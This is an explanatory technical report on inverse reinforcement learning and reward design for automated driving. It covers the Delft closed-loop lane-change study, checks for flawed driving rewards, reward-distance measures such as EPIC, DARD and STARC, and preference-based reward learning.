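When a planner uses the model only to predict what other drivers will do, the danger is less direct. The automated car might speed up because the model wrongly predicts that a neighbouring car will stay in its lane, or it might brake needlessly because the model predicts aggressive driving.

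The reward has four features:

- **Speed:** the squared difference from the driver's desired speed, which the researchers took to be the highest speed in the recording.
- **Lane keeping:** a bell curve across the road that peaks at the lane centre.
- **Road edge:** a bell curve that peaks half a lane's width outside the outermost marking.
- **Collision:** a two-dimensional bell curve around each other vehicle, which depends only on how far away that vehicle is.

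IRL sets the weight on each feature, including whether the feature counts as a reward or a penalty, but it doesn't change the feature's shape.

### Selecting the scenes

Siebinga and colleagues propose a three-step workflow: select comparable scenes, check which manoeuvre the model makes, and then check how it carries out the manoeuvre. They recommend selecting scenes automatically by type, such as all lane changes, because picking them by hand or by a narrow criterion such as speed would hide some of the variation in real driving.

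They used the HighD dataset, which drones recorded above German motorways. Each recording covers about 400 m of road, and a vehicle stays in view for about 14 seconds. In 57 of the 60 recordings, software found 5,581 cases in which a vehicle made a single lane change to the left. They left out changes to the right because German drivers must return to the right-hand lane when it is free, and no feature in the reward represents that rule.

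Siebinga and colleagues fitted a separate reward to each lane change, but the fit failed in 2,302 cases (41%). In almost all of these, the optimiser seemed to be moving towards a weight that rewarded the driver for being away from the desired speed. This may be because they defined desired speed as the driver's highest speed in the recording. A driver who follows a truck for ten seconds and then accelerates past it spends most of the recording well below that speed, and so appears to prefer driving slowly. They suggest that forcing the weight to be a penalty might have prevented the failures, but they didn't test that. They continued with the 3,279 lane changes that gave usable weights.

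### Checking the manoeuvre

For each of these rewards, a simulated car started where the human had started and drove for the length of the recording. The test was closed-loop, but the other vehicles replayed their recorded drives.

The researchers then classified each result by checking, in order, whether the car hit another vehicle, left the road, or changed lane. The first match determined the category, so a car that changed lane and then hit another vehicle counted as a collision. They classed cars that did none of these as staying behind the vehicle ahead.

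| Result | Simulated cars | Share of simulated cars | Share of human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed lane | 1,318 | 40.2% | 100% |
| Collided | 875 | 26.7% | 0% |
| Stayed behind | 593 | 18.1% | 0% |
| Left the road | 493 | 15.0% | 0% |

The simulated cars had two large advantages. Each drove in the same scene its reward was learned from, and each was given the future paths of all the vehicles around it. The table also leaves out the failed fits. If those count as failures, the method reproduced the human's lane change in only 24% of the original 5,581 cases.

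### Checking how the car carries it out

Siebinga and colleagues compared the safety margins of the cars that changed lane at the moment they crossed the lane marking. One measure was the inverse of the time to collision, which is zero when the gap to the vehicle ahead isn't closing and rises as a crash gets nearer. It averaged 0.47 per second for the model and 0.19 for the humans, which correspond to times to collision of about two and five seconds. The mean time gap was 0.85 seconds for the model and 1.05 for the humans.

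These differences are far too consistent across 1,076 pairs of drives to be due to chance. But they are small compared with the variation between lane changes (0.30 and 0.23 standard deviations), so many of the model's lane changes would look normal on their own.

The cars that stayed behind the vehicle ahead also drove differently from people. Human drivers let the gap drift back and forth around a preferred value, while most of the simulated cars kept closing in until they were tailgating. Because the selected recordings contained only lane changes, the researchers took 55 examples of human car following from elsewhere in the dataset for this comparison.

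The researchers did not set a pass mark at either step, because the error that a planner can tolerate depends on the planner.

### How learning lowers the collision weight

The collision feature depends on distance and ignores speed. The researchers chose its size by trying several values on the first 15 lane changes, and a standard deviation of 15 m along the road was among the best. At that size, the feature has a quarter of its maximum value when the centre of a car in the same lane is 25 m ahead. This value is the same whether that car is pulling away or the driver is closing on it at 10 m/s, in which case they will collide in two seconds if both cars are 5 m long.

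Human drivers distinguish between these cases. They often pull out right behind a faster car that has just passed them, because the gap is growing. Under this feature, that position counts as dangerous. Learning cannot shrink the feature or make it depend on speed, so it can fit the manoeuvre only by giving the feature a low weight.

An invented example shows how this leads to a crash. A driver is catching up with a slower car on the right, and a faster car has just passed on the left. Closeness is the collision feature's value divided by its maximum, and speed error has a weight of 1.

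| Moment | Option | Closeness | Speed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slower car still far ahead | Move left behind the faster car | 0.4 | 0 |
| Slower car still far ahead | Stay in lane | 0.1 | 0 |
| Slower car just ahead | Keep speed and hit it | 1 | 0 |
| Slower car just ahead | Brake | 0.5 | 0.2 |

The human moves left. Maximum entropy IRL gives that choice a probability of 35% when the weight on closeness is 2 and 49% when it is 0.2, so learning lowers the weight. Suppose the weight settles at 0.2.

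A car that maximises this reward stays in its lane instead of copying the lane change. Staying in lane still has the lower closeness, so any positive weight on closeness makes it the better option. The car therefore continues towards the slower vehicle. When it gets there, the penalty is 0.2 for keeping its speed and 0.3 for braking, so it drives into the vehicle ahead.

If an engineer had set the weight to 2 by hand, the car would also have stayed in lane at first, but then it would have braked and waited for a bigger gap on the left. Siebinga and colleagues similarly expect that, with hand-picked weights, the faulty feature in the real model would produce badly timed lane changes. Learning made the fault worse because it produced weights that lead to collisions.

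The bell curve's formula creates another weakness. The curve is steepest one standard deviation from the other vehicle and flattens closer in. Moving a metre closer adds about half as much penalty near the point of contact, at 5 m, as it does at 15 m. A car that plans only a moment ahead responds mainly to this slope, so the penalty does less to make it back off when a crash is near.

### Why more data does not repair the features

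In the example, a thousand more lane changes of the same kind would all push the weight down. But adding one drive in which the human comes up behind the slower car and brakes raises the best weight to about 1.5, and the simulated car then brakes too. It still doesn't pull out behind the faster car as the human did. More varied data can therefore prevent some of the crashes but leave the car too cautious to change lane. Siebinga and colleagues likewise expect only a slight improvement from more data, because they attribute the main fault to the features.

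When the learner lacks features that matter to the driver, none of the available rewards describes the driver. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) treats this as a separate problem from having many rewards that explain the same drives, because the learner has to find the missing features as well as the reward. *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations* (2018) uses driving as an example, since a person judges a scene by high-level features, while the car may have only what its distance sensors and cameras measure. The paper examines which features a teacher should give the learner, which more demonstrations would not reveal.

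The assumption about how drivers choose can also be wrong. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) works out how far a person's behaviour can depart from each standard assumption before the inferred reward becomes faulty, and notes that real human behaviour is much more complex than any of them. For example, a driver who changes lane out of habit could distort the weights even if the features were right.

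A missing feature can also make a weight too high. Naumann, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing the Suitability of Cost Functions for Explaining and Imitating Human Driving Behavior*, learned costs for driving in a lane, turning right and stopping. In the right turn, the weight on distance from the lane centre was very large. They doubt that drivers care especially about the lane centre when turning. Going straight would take less acceleration than turning, so they suspect the weight had to be large to make the turn the better option. A car that used the same weight on a straight road might stick rigidly to the centre.

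The same study found that the important features and the drivers' apparent preferences differed widely between the three situations. It left out interaction with other road users, so it can't show which collision feature works best.

### Limits of the Delft test

The model planned only five frames ahead, or 0.2 seconds. Under the researchers' limit on sideways acceleration, a car driving straight could move only about 3 cm sideways in that time. The model therefore could not compare the effort of changing lane with the benefit of getting past a truck. Siebinga and colleagues describe a driver who joined a slow, crowded left lane to overtake a truck farther ahead, and conclude that no set of weights would have reproduced this within the model's horizon.

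The short horizon also affects learning, because the method cut each recording into pieces as long as the horizon. Naumann and colleagues argue that such pieces can mislead, since braking for a stop sign makes sense only if the piece includes the sign. Likewise, a lane change whose benefit comes several seconds later makes sense only if the piece includes that benefit. A longer horizon might therefore have led to more lane changes and better weights, but the Delft researchers left that for future work.

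*Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives some reason to expect an improvement. Its model chooses among candidate trajectories that include complete lane changes, and in one example from an American highway, its prediction is very close to what the driver did. But a few examples are not enough to estimate a crash rate, and the model's features also differ from the Delft model's.

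Each Delft reward was learned from a single lane change, so the weights are sensitive to anything unusual in that drive. The vehicle model was also crude, with the car simulated as a point that could accelerate forwards at up to 20 m/s², about twice the acceleration of gravity. During learning, the researchers assumed that drivers control their speed directly, but in the test the car controlled its acceleration. These simplifications may account for some of the cars that left the road.

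In some of the 875 collisions, a recorded car may have hit the simulated car from behind, because the recorded cars could not react to it. Siebinga and colleagues identified the low collision weight by looking at several randomly chosen drives. They say that many of the colliding cars had learned from a human who moved into the feature's area, but they don't report how many. The journal version, *A Human Factors Approach to Validating Driver Models* (2022), has the same numbers and limits.

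For these reasons, 26.7% is not an estimate of how often planners with learned rewards crash. The mechanism behind the crashes is the stronger result, because it requires only a collision feature that covers space drivers safely use, weights fitted to those drivers, and a planner that maximises the resulting reward.

### Features that match how people judge danger

Siebinga and colleagues recommend taking features from research on human drivers, for example by replacing the distance-based collision feature with one based on time to collision. For the two cars 25 m ahead, the new feature would be zero for the car pulling away and large for the one the driver will hit in two seconds. A human who moves in behind the faster car would then no longer appear careless, so this behavior would not cause the learning algorithm to lower the collision feature's weight.

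The reward would also need a time-gap feature to penalise close following at a steady speed. The Delft researchers did not train a model with the new features, so their study doesn't show how many of the crashes these features would prevent.

Other studies have found that better features improve predictions. *Courteous Autonomous Cars* (2018) learned cost functions from 100 lane changes on a Californian highway, with and without a feature for how much a driver inconveniences others, and tested them on 53 more. The version with this feature reproduced the human drives better. Gonon and Billard's *Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Pedestrian–robot Coordination* (2023) used a feature for anticipating collisions, taken from research on pedestrian behavior. Its models predicted movement in crowds better than a recent related method. Both results support choosing features by what people respond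 to, though neither is a crash rate.

With suitable features, learning the weights can also work better than setting them by hand. *Conditional Predictive Behavior Planning with Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Human-like Autonomous Driving* (2022) compared ways of setting the weights on features for speed, comfort, traffic rules and safety, while keeping the features and the prediction of other cars the same. Both IRL methods produced plans closer to human driving than an expert's manual weights did, and maximum entropy IRL was slightly better than the other.

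Another option is to learn the size of the danger zone together with the weights. *Test-Driven Inverse Reinforcement Learning Using Scenario-Based Testing* (Fischer, Werling and colleagues) does this because human drivers often keep a shorter distance than a standard safety formula prescribes. The method adjusts a cost function until the simulated car passes a set of tests. For recorded traffic, each test required the car to end at about the same distance from the car ahead as the human driver had, or at about the same speed. After training on six tests from three scenes, the car passed 24 of 30 tests in 15 other scenes.

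Siebinga and colleagues argue that changing the size or shape of a distance-based feature will not solve the problem. This is compatible with the position of Fischer and colleagues, because their cost function for recorded traffic also penalises any difference in speed from the car ahead, which discourages approaching it fast. Fischer and colleagues tested only car following along a recorded path, so their method has not been tested on the lane changes that caused trouble in Delft.

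The Delft researchers also suggest allowing for differences between drivers. In *Expressing Diverse Human Driving Behavior with Probabilistic Rewards and Online Inference*, Sun, Wu and colleagues (2020) learn a distribution of cost functions, and the driving styles they extracted matched what people perceived in a user study. Learning a distribution would help if one driver accepts smaller gaps than another, but it would not fix a feature that scores the same gap wrongly for every driver.

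The Delft group later moved away from the assumption that drivers maximise a reward at every moment. *A merging interaction model explains human drivers' behaviour* (2023) presents the group's model of drivers who keep to their plan until the perceived probability of a collision exceeds a threshold, and only then make a new plan. The model matched how pairs of people behaved in a simplified merging task. The model's measure of risk is very simple, and the paper proposes a richer one for real merging.

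### Newer rewards in closed-loop tests

None of the newer studies described here repeats the Delft test with only the collision feature changed, so they can't show whether that change would remove the crashes. They do show that learning a reward doesn't have to lead to crashes. Baidu's learned rewards, for example, led to no collisions in simulation, although that experiment covered only the car's speed, not lane changes.

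Many newer rewards avoid the Delft mechanism because they don't infer the collision penalty from human driving. In one experiment, *DriveReward* trains driving models on a learned prediction of the NAVSIM score, which drops to zero for a collision. The prediction can still be wrong, but examples of humans safely entering small gaps would not lead it to penalize crashes too lightly.

*Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) uses a hand-designed reward with separate penalties for collisions and for a short time to collision. The collision penalty rises with speed. The time-to-collision threshold varies randomly between 0 and 10 seconds during training, so the simulated drivers keep different margins. This is close to the kind of feature the Delft researchers recommended, but people chose the weights and their ranges.

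A collision penalty can also outweigh the rest of the reward. *DriveVLM-RL* (2026) compares its method with one whose reward is little more than a penalty for crashing. Under that reward, the car learned to stay almost still. Its collision rate during training was low, at 0.083, but it covered so little ground that it had an extremely high number of collisions per kilometre. Closed-loop tests therefore need to report progress as well as crashes.

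Planners that learn by imitation, without an explicit reward, also collide in closed loop. *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners* (2026) adds a stage that corrects such a planner's output before the car follows it. On 220 simulated routes, this reduced collisions from 117 to 97, and collisions per kilometre from 8.19 to 5.62. These crashes can't come from a collision weight that IRL set too low, because the planners have no such weight.

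The researchers also tested the planner on the first 36 routes with parts of the correcting stage removed. Without an explicit check for whether the outlines of two vehicles would overlap, collisions rose from 10 to 17, while the distance driven hardly changed. Without the term that rewards progress, there were 2 collisions, but the car completed 58% of its routes on average instead of 75%. Because the overlap check prevented crashes with little effect on the distance driven, it is a useful safeguard for a planner whose learned weights may undervalue a collision.

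## What can be checked before a car drives by the reward?

Engineers can find some faults in a reward by calculation, before it controls a real or simulated car. They can score two imagined drives and check that the better one scores higher, work out how much crash risk a car would accept to maximize the reward, or measure how much the reward differs from another. When Knox and colleagues tried the first test on published, hand-designed driving rewards, most gave a trip that ends in a crash a higher score than staying parked. The same tests work on a learned reward, but if it was learned from crash-free recordings, its crash penalty is almost undetermined.

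### The eight checks

Knox and colleagues published their list of checks in 2021 and a journal version in 2023. A reward that fails any of the first four checks is faulty, while failing one of the last four is only a warning.

| Check | Sign of a problem | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unsafe shaping | Points for how the car drives instead of for what it achieves | A penalty on lane changes discourages moving away from an erratic driver |
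| 2. Preference order | The drive that people agree is worse scores higher | A crash outscores staying parked |
| 3. Risk tolerance | Driving outscores staying parked at an unacceptable crash rate | One crash per kilometre |
| 4. Loopholes | A bad habit earns points | The car circles to collect the same progress points again |
| 5. Missing features | An outcome that matters has no effect on the score | Nothing measures passenger comfort |
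| 6. Redundant features | Two features count the same outcome | A collision penalty and a repair-cost penalty both count damage to the car |
| 7. Trial and error | The designer adjusted the reward until the car drove well | The weights suit only the roads used for tuning |
| 8. Incomplete description | The discount, the time step or the rule for ending a trip is missing | Nobody else can calculate the score of a drive |

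"Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving" applied its checks to 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving and studied ten of them in detail, mostly through correspondence with their authors. Thirteen of the 19 clearly rewarded heuristics, such as staying near the lane centre, overtaking or steering straight, instead of outcomes, and two more arguably did. In one racing study, the cars missed the best line through the track because the reward kept them in the middle. All eight research teams that explained how they designed their reward had used trial and error. Only one of the ten papers studied in detail described the whole problem thoroughly.

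Some checks need adapting for a learned reward. Distance from the lane centre is a heuristic if the aim is to arrive safely, but it is part of the outcome if the aim is to drive like a particular person. Engineers who keep changing the features, the discount or the training drives until the car drives well are still tuning by trial and error, even though a computer sets the weights. A complete description also has to cover how the planner generates its candidates, because the learned weights depend on them.

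Knox and colleagues discuss learned rewards only briefly. They note that a neural network could remove the need to choose features by hand, but they see no way to evaluate a learned reward without already knowing the correct one. They therefore offer their checks as a partial evaluation.

### Does a crash outscore staying parked?

For the preference test, an engineer chooses two drives that nearly everyone would rank the same way and calculates the total score of each. Knox and colleagues compared a trip that goes well until the car crashes halfway with one in which the car never leaves its parking space. Nine of the ten papers allowed the calculation, and seven of those nine rewards gave the crash the higher score. (One of the seven was for a racing video game, which they say nobody should judge by real-world safety standards.)

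Under the reward published with CARLA, an open driving simulator, a car that crashes halfway through a 1 km trip scores 501 points, while a parked car scores 0. The moving car earns 1 point per metre of progress, which gives it 500 points, and 3 more for reaching 60 km/h. It loses 2 points for leaving its lane as it crashes and at most 0.00002 points for the damage itself.

A reward that gives points in proportion to the distance covered has a less obvious fault. It gives a taxi service that drops every passenger halfway the same score as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before they start, even though Knox and colleagues would much prefer the second service for their own commutes.

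The result of a preference test can also depend on how far ahead the planner looks. Abouelazm and colleagues describe a car that might crash into a stationary obstacle because waiting would lose more reward in the long run. Suppose waiting loses 1 point per second, and a collision loses 10 points and ends the trip. A planner that looks five seconds ahead waits, because that loses only 5 points, but one that looks 15 seconds ahead drives into the obstacle. Engineers should therefore run the test with the horizon and discount that the car will use.

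### How much crash risk does the reward accept?

A reward can rank the three outcomes correctly, with a successful trip above staying parked and staying parked above a crash, and still accept far too many crashes. The indifference test finds the probability of success, p, at which driving and staying parked have the same expected score:

score(parked) = p × score(success) + (1 − p) × score(crash)

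Suppose a reward gives 1 point per kilometre and takes away 100 for a crash, and a 10 km trip may end in a crash halfway. A successful trip scores 10, a crash scores 5 − 100 = −95, and staying parked scores 0. The two sides are equal when

0 = 10p − 95(1 − p), so p = 95/105 ≈ 0.905

At that probability, the car makes 9.5 successful trips for every crash. It covers 95 km on the successful trips and 5 km on the one that ends in a crash, so driving and staying parked score the same at one crash per 100 km. A car that crashes less often scores better by driving than by staying parked.

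With 1 point per kilometre and nothing for staying parked, driving and staying parked score equally when the number of kilometres per crash equals the crash penalty. The estimates that Knox and colleagues use imply about 75,000 km per police-reported crash for American drivers aged 16 and 17. They put the risk when drunk at 37 times the normal risk, which implies about 2,000 km per crash for drunk drivers of that age. The penalty in the example would have to rise from 100 to 2,000 to match the drunk teenagers and to 75,000 to match the sober ones, who still crash more often than drivers in their fifties.

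None of the nine rewards required safer driving than the drunk teenager's. Only two passed the preference test, and they broke even at one crash every 0.11 km and every 1.02 km. The first, for crossing an intersection, gave 1 point for getting across and subtracted 10 for a collision, with a small penalty for time. Under that reward, crossing was worthwhile even if almost one attempt in six ended in a crash.

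The indifference point also depends on how the engineer scores the parked car. The stricter of the two rewards subtracts 0.1 points for each tenth of a second, and Knox and colleagues let the parked car lose points for 120 seconds. If it lost points for 240 seconds instead, the indifference point would fall from 1.02 km to about 0.42 km per crash. If the parked car lost no points, even a perfect trip would score worse than staying parked, because the trip loses points for the time it takes. Anyone who reports an indifference point should therefore state how many points the parked car loses.

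One argument against a large penalty is that a car learning by trial and error drives badly at first, so it may learn to avoid the penalty by not moving, much like the almost stationary car in *DriveVLM-RL*. Knox and colleagues answer that training can start with a car that already drives competently, or with a small penalty that rises to its true value as the car improves.

A planner that chooses among predicted trajectories doesn't have to crash to learn, so this matters less. But a large penalty makes its scores very sensitive to errors in the predicted chance of a crash. With a penalty of 75,000, an error of one in 10,000 in that chance changes the score by 7.5 points, equal to 7.5 km of progress. That may be a good reason to keep a separate collision constraint as well.

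### Crash penalties from crash-free drives

In crash-free recordings, a feature that registers only actual collisions is always zero for the human drive. If the planner has already removed every candidate that crashes, the feature's expected value is also zero, so maximum entropy IRL leaves its weight at the initial value, whether an expert chose that value or it was set at random. If the training method also penalises large weights, the weight shrinks towards zero.

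If some candidates do crash, learning raises the penalty, but the data soon stop having much influence on it. Suppose every scene offers one safe trajectory and one that crashes, and the two are otherwise equal. With a crash penalty of w, the model gives the crash a probability of

p(crash) = 1 / (1 + exp(w))

With a penalty of 10, the probability of 1,000 scenes in a row without a crash is 96% under the model. With a penalty of 20, it is almost exactly 100%, so a larger penalty can hardly raise it. The recordings are therefore barely useful for choosing between 10 and 20, and they can't be used to choose between 20 and 75,000. If a kilometre of progress is worth 1 point in the same reward, one crash cancels out 10, 20 or 75,000 km of progress, depending on the penalty.

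The drives show that people avoid crashes, but not how much time or comfort they would give up to make a crash slightly less likely. A badly designed collision feature makes this tradeoff even harder to learn, as in the Delft test, where learning lowered the feature's weight to fit safe lane changes.

The indifference test can expose this problem in a learned reward. The overall size of the weights does not affect the result, because doubling every weight doubles all three scores. For a planner that looks only a few seconds ahead, an engineer can compare short manoeuvres instead of whole trips. Suppose the reward subtracts 1 point for the time lost by staying behind a truck and 20 points for a crash. An overtake that avoids the delay then scores higher on average than staying behind, as long as its chance of a crash is below 5%.

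Engineers could instead set the crash penalty from evidence outside the recordings. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every feature in money. The US Department of Transportation, for example, valued preventing one death at $11.6 million in 2020. Knox and colleagues did not know of anyone who had used such a reward for automated driving, and they found other features, such as obeying the law, harder to convert into money. But even a rough figure from outside the data would be more informative than a weight that training left at its starting value.

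### Measuring the distance between two rewards

With a mathematical distance, an engineer could compare a learned reward with a trusted one without running a planner. Subtracting one reward from the other is a misleading way to measure that distance. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out in *STARC* that doubling a reward changes its numbers but not the behaviour it favours. They also note that a tiny reward and its negative have similar numbers but favour opposite behaviour. A useful distance first has to remove differences, such as scale, that do not affect which behaviour a reward favours.

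Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, proposed a distance called EPIC, which removes overall scale and shaping, the bonuses for entering a state that cancel when the car leaves it. For a step from state s to state s′, EPIC corrects the reward as follows:

corrected R = R + γ × (average reward for leaving s′) − (average reward for leaving s) − γ × (overall average)

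A bonus attached to a state changes the reward of the step and the averages by opposite amounts, so it cancels. EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between the two corrected rewards over a sample of steps:

distance = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for unrelated ones and 1 for opposites.

Gleave and colleagues prove a limit on how much reward a car can lose under one reward function by following the best policy for another. The limit holds even if the environment changes. It is proportional to the distance between the two functions and to a factor K, which is large if the sample contains too few of the steps that either policy would take. For example, with a discount of 0.99, rewards between −1 and 1, and a distance of 0.01, the limit can be as high as 16K. The largest possible loss is 200, so the limit no longer rules out any possible loss once K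 exceeds 12.5. If one of the policies leads to crashes and the sample contains none, no finite K is large enough for the limit to hold.

EPIC also has to evaluate impossible steps, such as a car jumping from one road to another. A learned reward can give arbitrary values for these steps because nothing like them occurred in training. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) therefore introduces DARD, which also removes the effects of shaping and scale but uses a model of how the world changes to stay close to possible steps.

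In one of their tests, an agent had to reach a goal while avoiding bouncing balls. One learned reward led to navigation at least as good as the true reward did. EPIC put its distance from the true reward at 0.69, about the same as for an unrelated reward, while DARD put it at 0.03. However, Wulfe and colleagues do not prove a limit on the loss, and they found that DARD is sensitive to noise when neighbouring steps have almost the same reward. That could be a problem for driving, where features often change smoothly and time steps are short.

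STARC, a family of distances, also ignores how an action's reward is divided among its possible outcomes, as long as the average stays the same, because this has no effect on behaviour. A STARC distance is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies in the same order. Skalse and colleagues prove that it bounds the worst-case loss from above and below, so a small distance guarantees a small loss and a large distance means a large loss is possible. The proof assumes a finite number of states.

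Across 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, the correlation between distance and loss was 0.86 for a STARC distance and 0.78 for both EPIC and DARD. Estimates of the distance were less accurate in a continuous environment. In a simulated reaching task, the estimated distance between the true reward and a shaped copy of it was 0.90, although the real distance is zero. The estimate for the exact opposite of the true reward was 1.71. The estimates still ranked the rewards in the expected order, so they may be more useful for ranking than as absolute values.

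A seriously flawed reward can also have a small measured distance if the sample misses the flaw. Gleave and colleagues showed this with a reward called Mirage, which matches the true reward everywhere except near one out-of-the-way place, where it gives a higher reward than at the real goal. On steps taken by an expert, the EPIC distance was only 0.00005. But an agent trained on Mirage scored −30.4 by the true reward, compared with −5.2 for an agent trained on the true reward. The distance was 0.40 on a mixture of expert and random steps, which revealed the flaw.

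Wulfe and colleagues describe a similar risk in driving. If neither the recordings nor the model of the world includes collisions, DARD may fail to distinguish a reward that penalises crashes from one that doesn't.

### The missing reference reward

All three distances compare one reward with another, and nobody has the true reward of a human driver. Gleave and colleagues acknowledge that comparing a learned reward with the true one is rarely possible outside benchmarks. They suggest learning rewards with several methods and looking for clusters, since a reward that many methods agree on is more likely to be correct. In driving, such agreement is weak evidence if all the methods use the same crash-free recordings and features, because they can then make the same mistake.

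Wulfe and colleagues propose that experts label a small set of drives by hand and that a computer learns a reference reward from those labels, so any error in the labels affects the comparison. They also propose measuring how far a reward moves from its previous version when it is retrained on new drives, which may be more practical for a car maker. A large distance would be a reason to repeat the driving tests, but a small one would be reassuring only if the earlier version drove well and the sample included rare, dangerous scenes. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient needs no reference reward, because it compares a reward's ranking of drives with a person's.

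### Comparing learned weights with the expert's

The distance between the learned reward and an obvious reference, the expert-tuned reward, cannot show which of the two is better. A list of the weights is even less informative, because the features may overlap so much on the available roads that many combinations of weights produce the same driving.

Suppose an expert gives jerk a weight of 1 and lateral acceleration a weight of 3, while the learned reward has weights of 3 and 1. On a test road with many short bends, every candidate trajectory happens to have equal amounts of both features. Both rewards then subtract four times that amount, so the planner chooses the same trajectories with either set of weights, and any distance between the rewards calculated from this road is zero.

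The car next reaches a long, steady bend. Taking it fast adds 1 unit of lateral acceleration and almost no jerk, and saves time worth 2 points. The expert's weights subtract 3 points for the extra acceleration, so the car slows down. The learned weights subtract only 1 point, so the car takes the bend fast.

Gleave and colleagues also tested a simpler distance between reward functions, based on the correlation between the total scores of trajectories. It can fail when trajectories begin in different states, because shaping can shift the scores from each starting state by a different arbitrary amount. That problem disappears within one planning cycle, where all the candidates start from the same state. But with thousands of candidates, the correlation depends mostly on trajectories that the car would never drive.

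A more useful check is to count how often the two rewards select different trajectories from the same stored candidates. If they disagree in 3% of the planning cycles, an engineer can concentrate on those scenes, measure the safety margins and ask people which choice is better. This works only if the recordings are varied enough. In the example, only a recording with a long bend would reveal the difference.

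### Searching for flaws automatically

Abouelazm and colleagues argue that nobody can check a driving reward thoroughly by hand. For example, if a traffic scene had just ten properties with five possible values each, there would be almost 10 million different scenes. They suggest starting with software that generates critical traffic scenarios, which has developed further since their review.

*AuthSim* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to train a nearby vehicle to endanger the automated car while behaving plausibly. *RCG* (2025) guides its search with data from real crashes, because existing methods often produce simplistic or unrealistic behaviour. Training automated cars on its scenes improved their success rate by an average of 9.2% across seven evaluation settings.

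In *AED* (2025), a language model writes several reward functions for the search itself. The system trains one agent with each, and people use measured results and videos to pick the best and the worst. The best becomes the starting point for the next round. *A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation* (2026) also describes learned searches as a way to actively expose failures, since critical events are rare and expensive to collect on real roads.

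These tools test how a car drives, not its reward, and a crash may have other causes. To find the cause, an engineer could compare the crash with the safest trajectory that was physically possible, and score both by what actually happens in the scene:

- If no safe trajectory existed, the scene reveals nothing about the reward at that moment, though an earlier choice may have been at fault.
- If the planner never generated the safe trajectory, the fault lies in how it generates candidates.
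- If the planner generated it but the crash has the higher score, the reward is at fault.
- If the safe trajectory has the higher score and the car still crashed, the likely cause is a wrong prediction or poor control.

In the invented lane-change example based on the Delft test, hitting the slower car scored higher than braking, which suggests that the reward is at fault. Knox and colleagues recommend a similar comparison for finding loopholes. They suggest taking a drive with some undesirable behaviour, changing it as little as possible to remove that behaviour, and checking which version scores higher.

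Software could also search for flaws in the reward directly. It would vary the scene to find the largest value of

score(unsafe drive) − score(safe drive)

Any positive value is a failed preference test. The search needs no closed-loop simulation, so a computer could examine far more scenes in the same time. It needs a definition of "unsafe" that does not come from the reward, such as a collision or a time gap below half a second. Unlike Gu's exhaustive model checker, the search can miss flaws. It also concentrates on difficult scenes, so the share of scenes where it finds a flaw does not indicate how often that flaw would cause trouble on the road.

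## Can a learned reward produce a chosen driving style?

A learned reward can produce clearly different driving styles in simulation. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) learned rewards for aggressive and timid driving in a racing game. Cars trained on the aggressive reward averaged 24 collisions per race, compared with one for cars trained on the timid reward. Reproducing a particular person's style is harder. In *Driving Like Yourself*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) adapted a driving model to each of 50 people, but the adapted models resembled their drivers only about as much as two different people resemble each other.

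### Learning from comparisons

Inverse reinforcement learning requires somebody to drive in the desired style. In preference learning, a person instead compares two drives and chooses the one that fits the style better. The person doesn't have to be able to drive that way, and simulated drives can include crashes, which are missing from ordinary recordings.

The standard model of such choices, named after Bradley and Terry, gives each drive a total score G. It assumes that the person chooses drive 1 with probability

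P(1 over 2) = exp(G₁) / (exp(G₁) + exp(G₂))

This is the maximum entropy formula with only two candidates. A drive that scores 1 point more is chosen 73% of the time, and one that scores 3 points more is chosen 95% of the time. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, which makes the person's actual choices as probable as possible. Like demonstrations, comparisons can leave some weights undetermined.

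### Counting agreements

The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, from *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, measures how well a reward's ranking of pairs matches a person's:

coefficient = (A − D) / √((A + D + R)(A + D + H))

A is the number of pairs that the reward and the human rank the same way, and D is the number they rank in opposite ways. R is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and H is the number tied only for the human. The result runs from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement. Without ties, it is the share of agreements minus the share of disagreements, so 0.62 means agreement on 81% of the pairs.

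The paper's example reward gives 10 points for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A risky trip that ends in a crash one time in ten then scores 4 on average. Suppose a person ranks the safe trip highest, followed by staying parked, the risky trip and the certain crash. The reward's ranking matches the person's on five of the six pairs of options but puts the risky trip above staying parked, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. If a crash scores −90, the risky trip ties with staying parked, and the coefficient rises to 5/√(6 × 5) = 0.91. If a crash scores below −90, the coefficient is 1.

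A reward under which a crash on every tenth trip is acceptable can therefore still reach 0.67. The coefficient weights every pair equally, regardless of the stakes, so engineers should read the list of disagreements as well as the total.

Doubling all the weights leaves the coefficient unchanged, which is an advantage over expected distance and expected value difference. But the coefficient is imprecise when the sample is small. With 25 independent pairs and 80% agreement, its standard error is about 0.16.

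### Tuning a lander by hand

Muslimani and colleagues tested whether seeing the coefficient helps people tune a reward. Eleven reinforcement learning practitioners set the eight reward weights in Lunar Lander, a simple simulation where a craft must land between two flags. One of the researchers had compared 148 pairs of video clips, and the participants saw 15 of these pairs. After each change to the weights, all participants saw how their reward scored each clip, and six also saw the coefficient.

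The researchers then trained landers on each person's final reward. The landers reached the pad in 63% of attempts for the group that saw the coefficient and 20% for the other group (p = 0.04 in a one-sided test). Participants who saw the coefficient also reported about 30% less mental workload, but they still adjusted the weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 in the other group.

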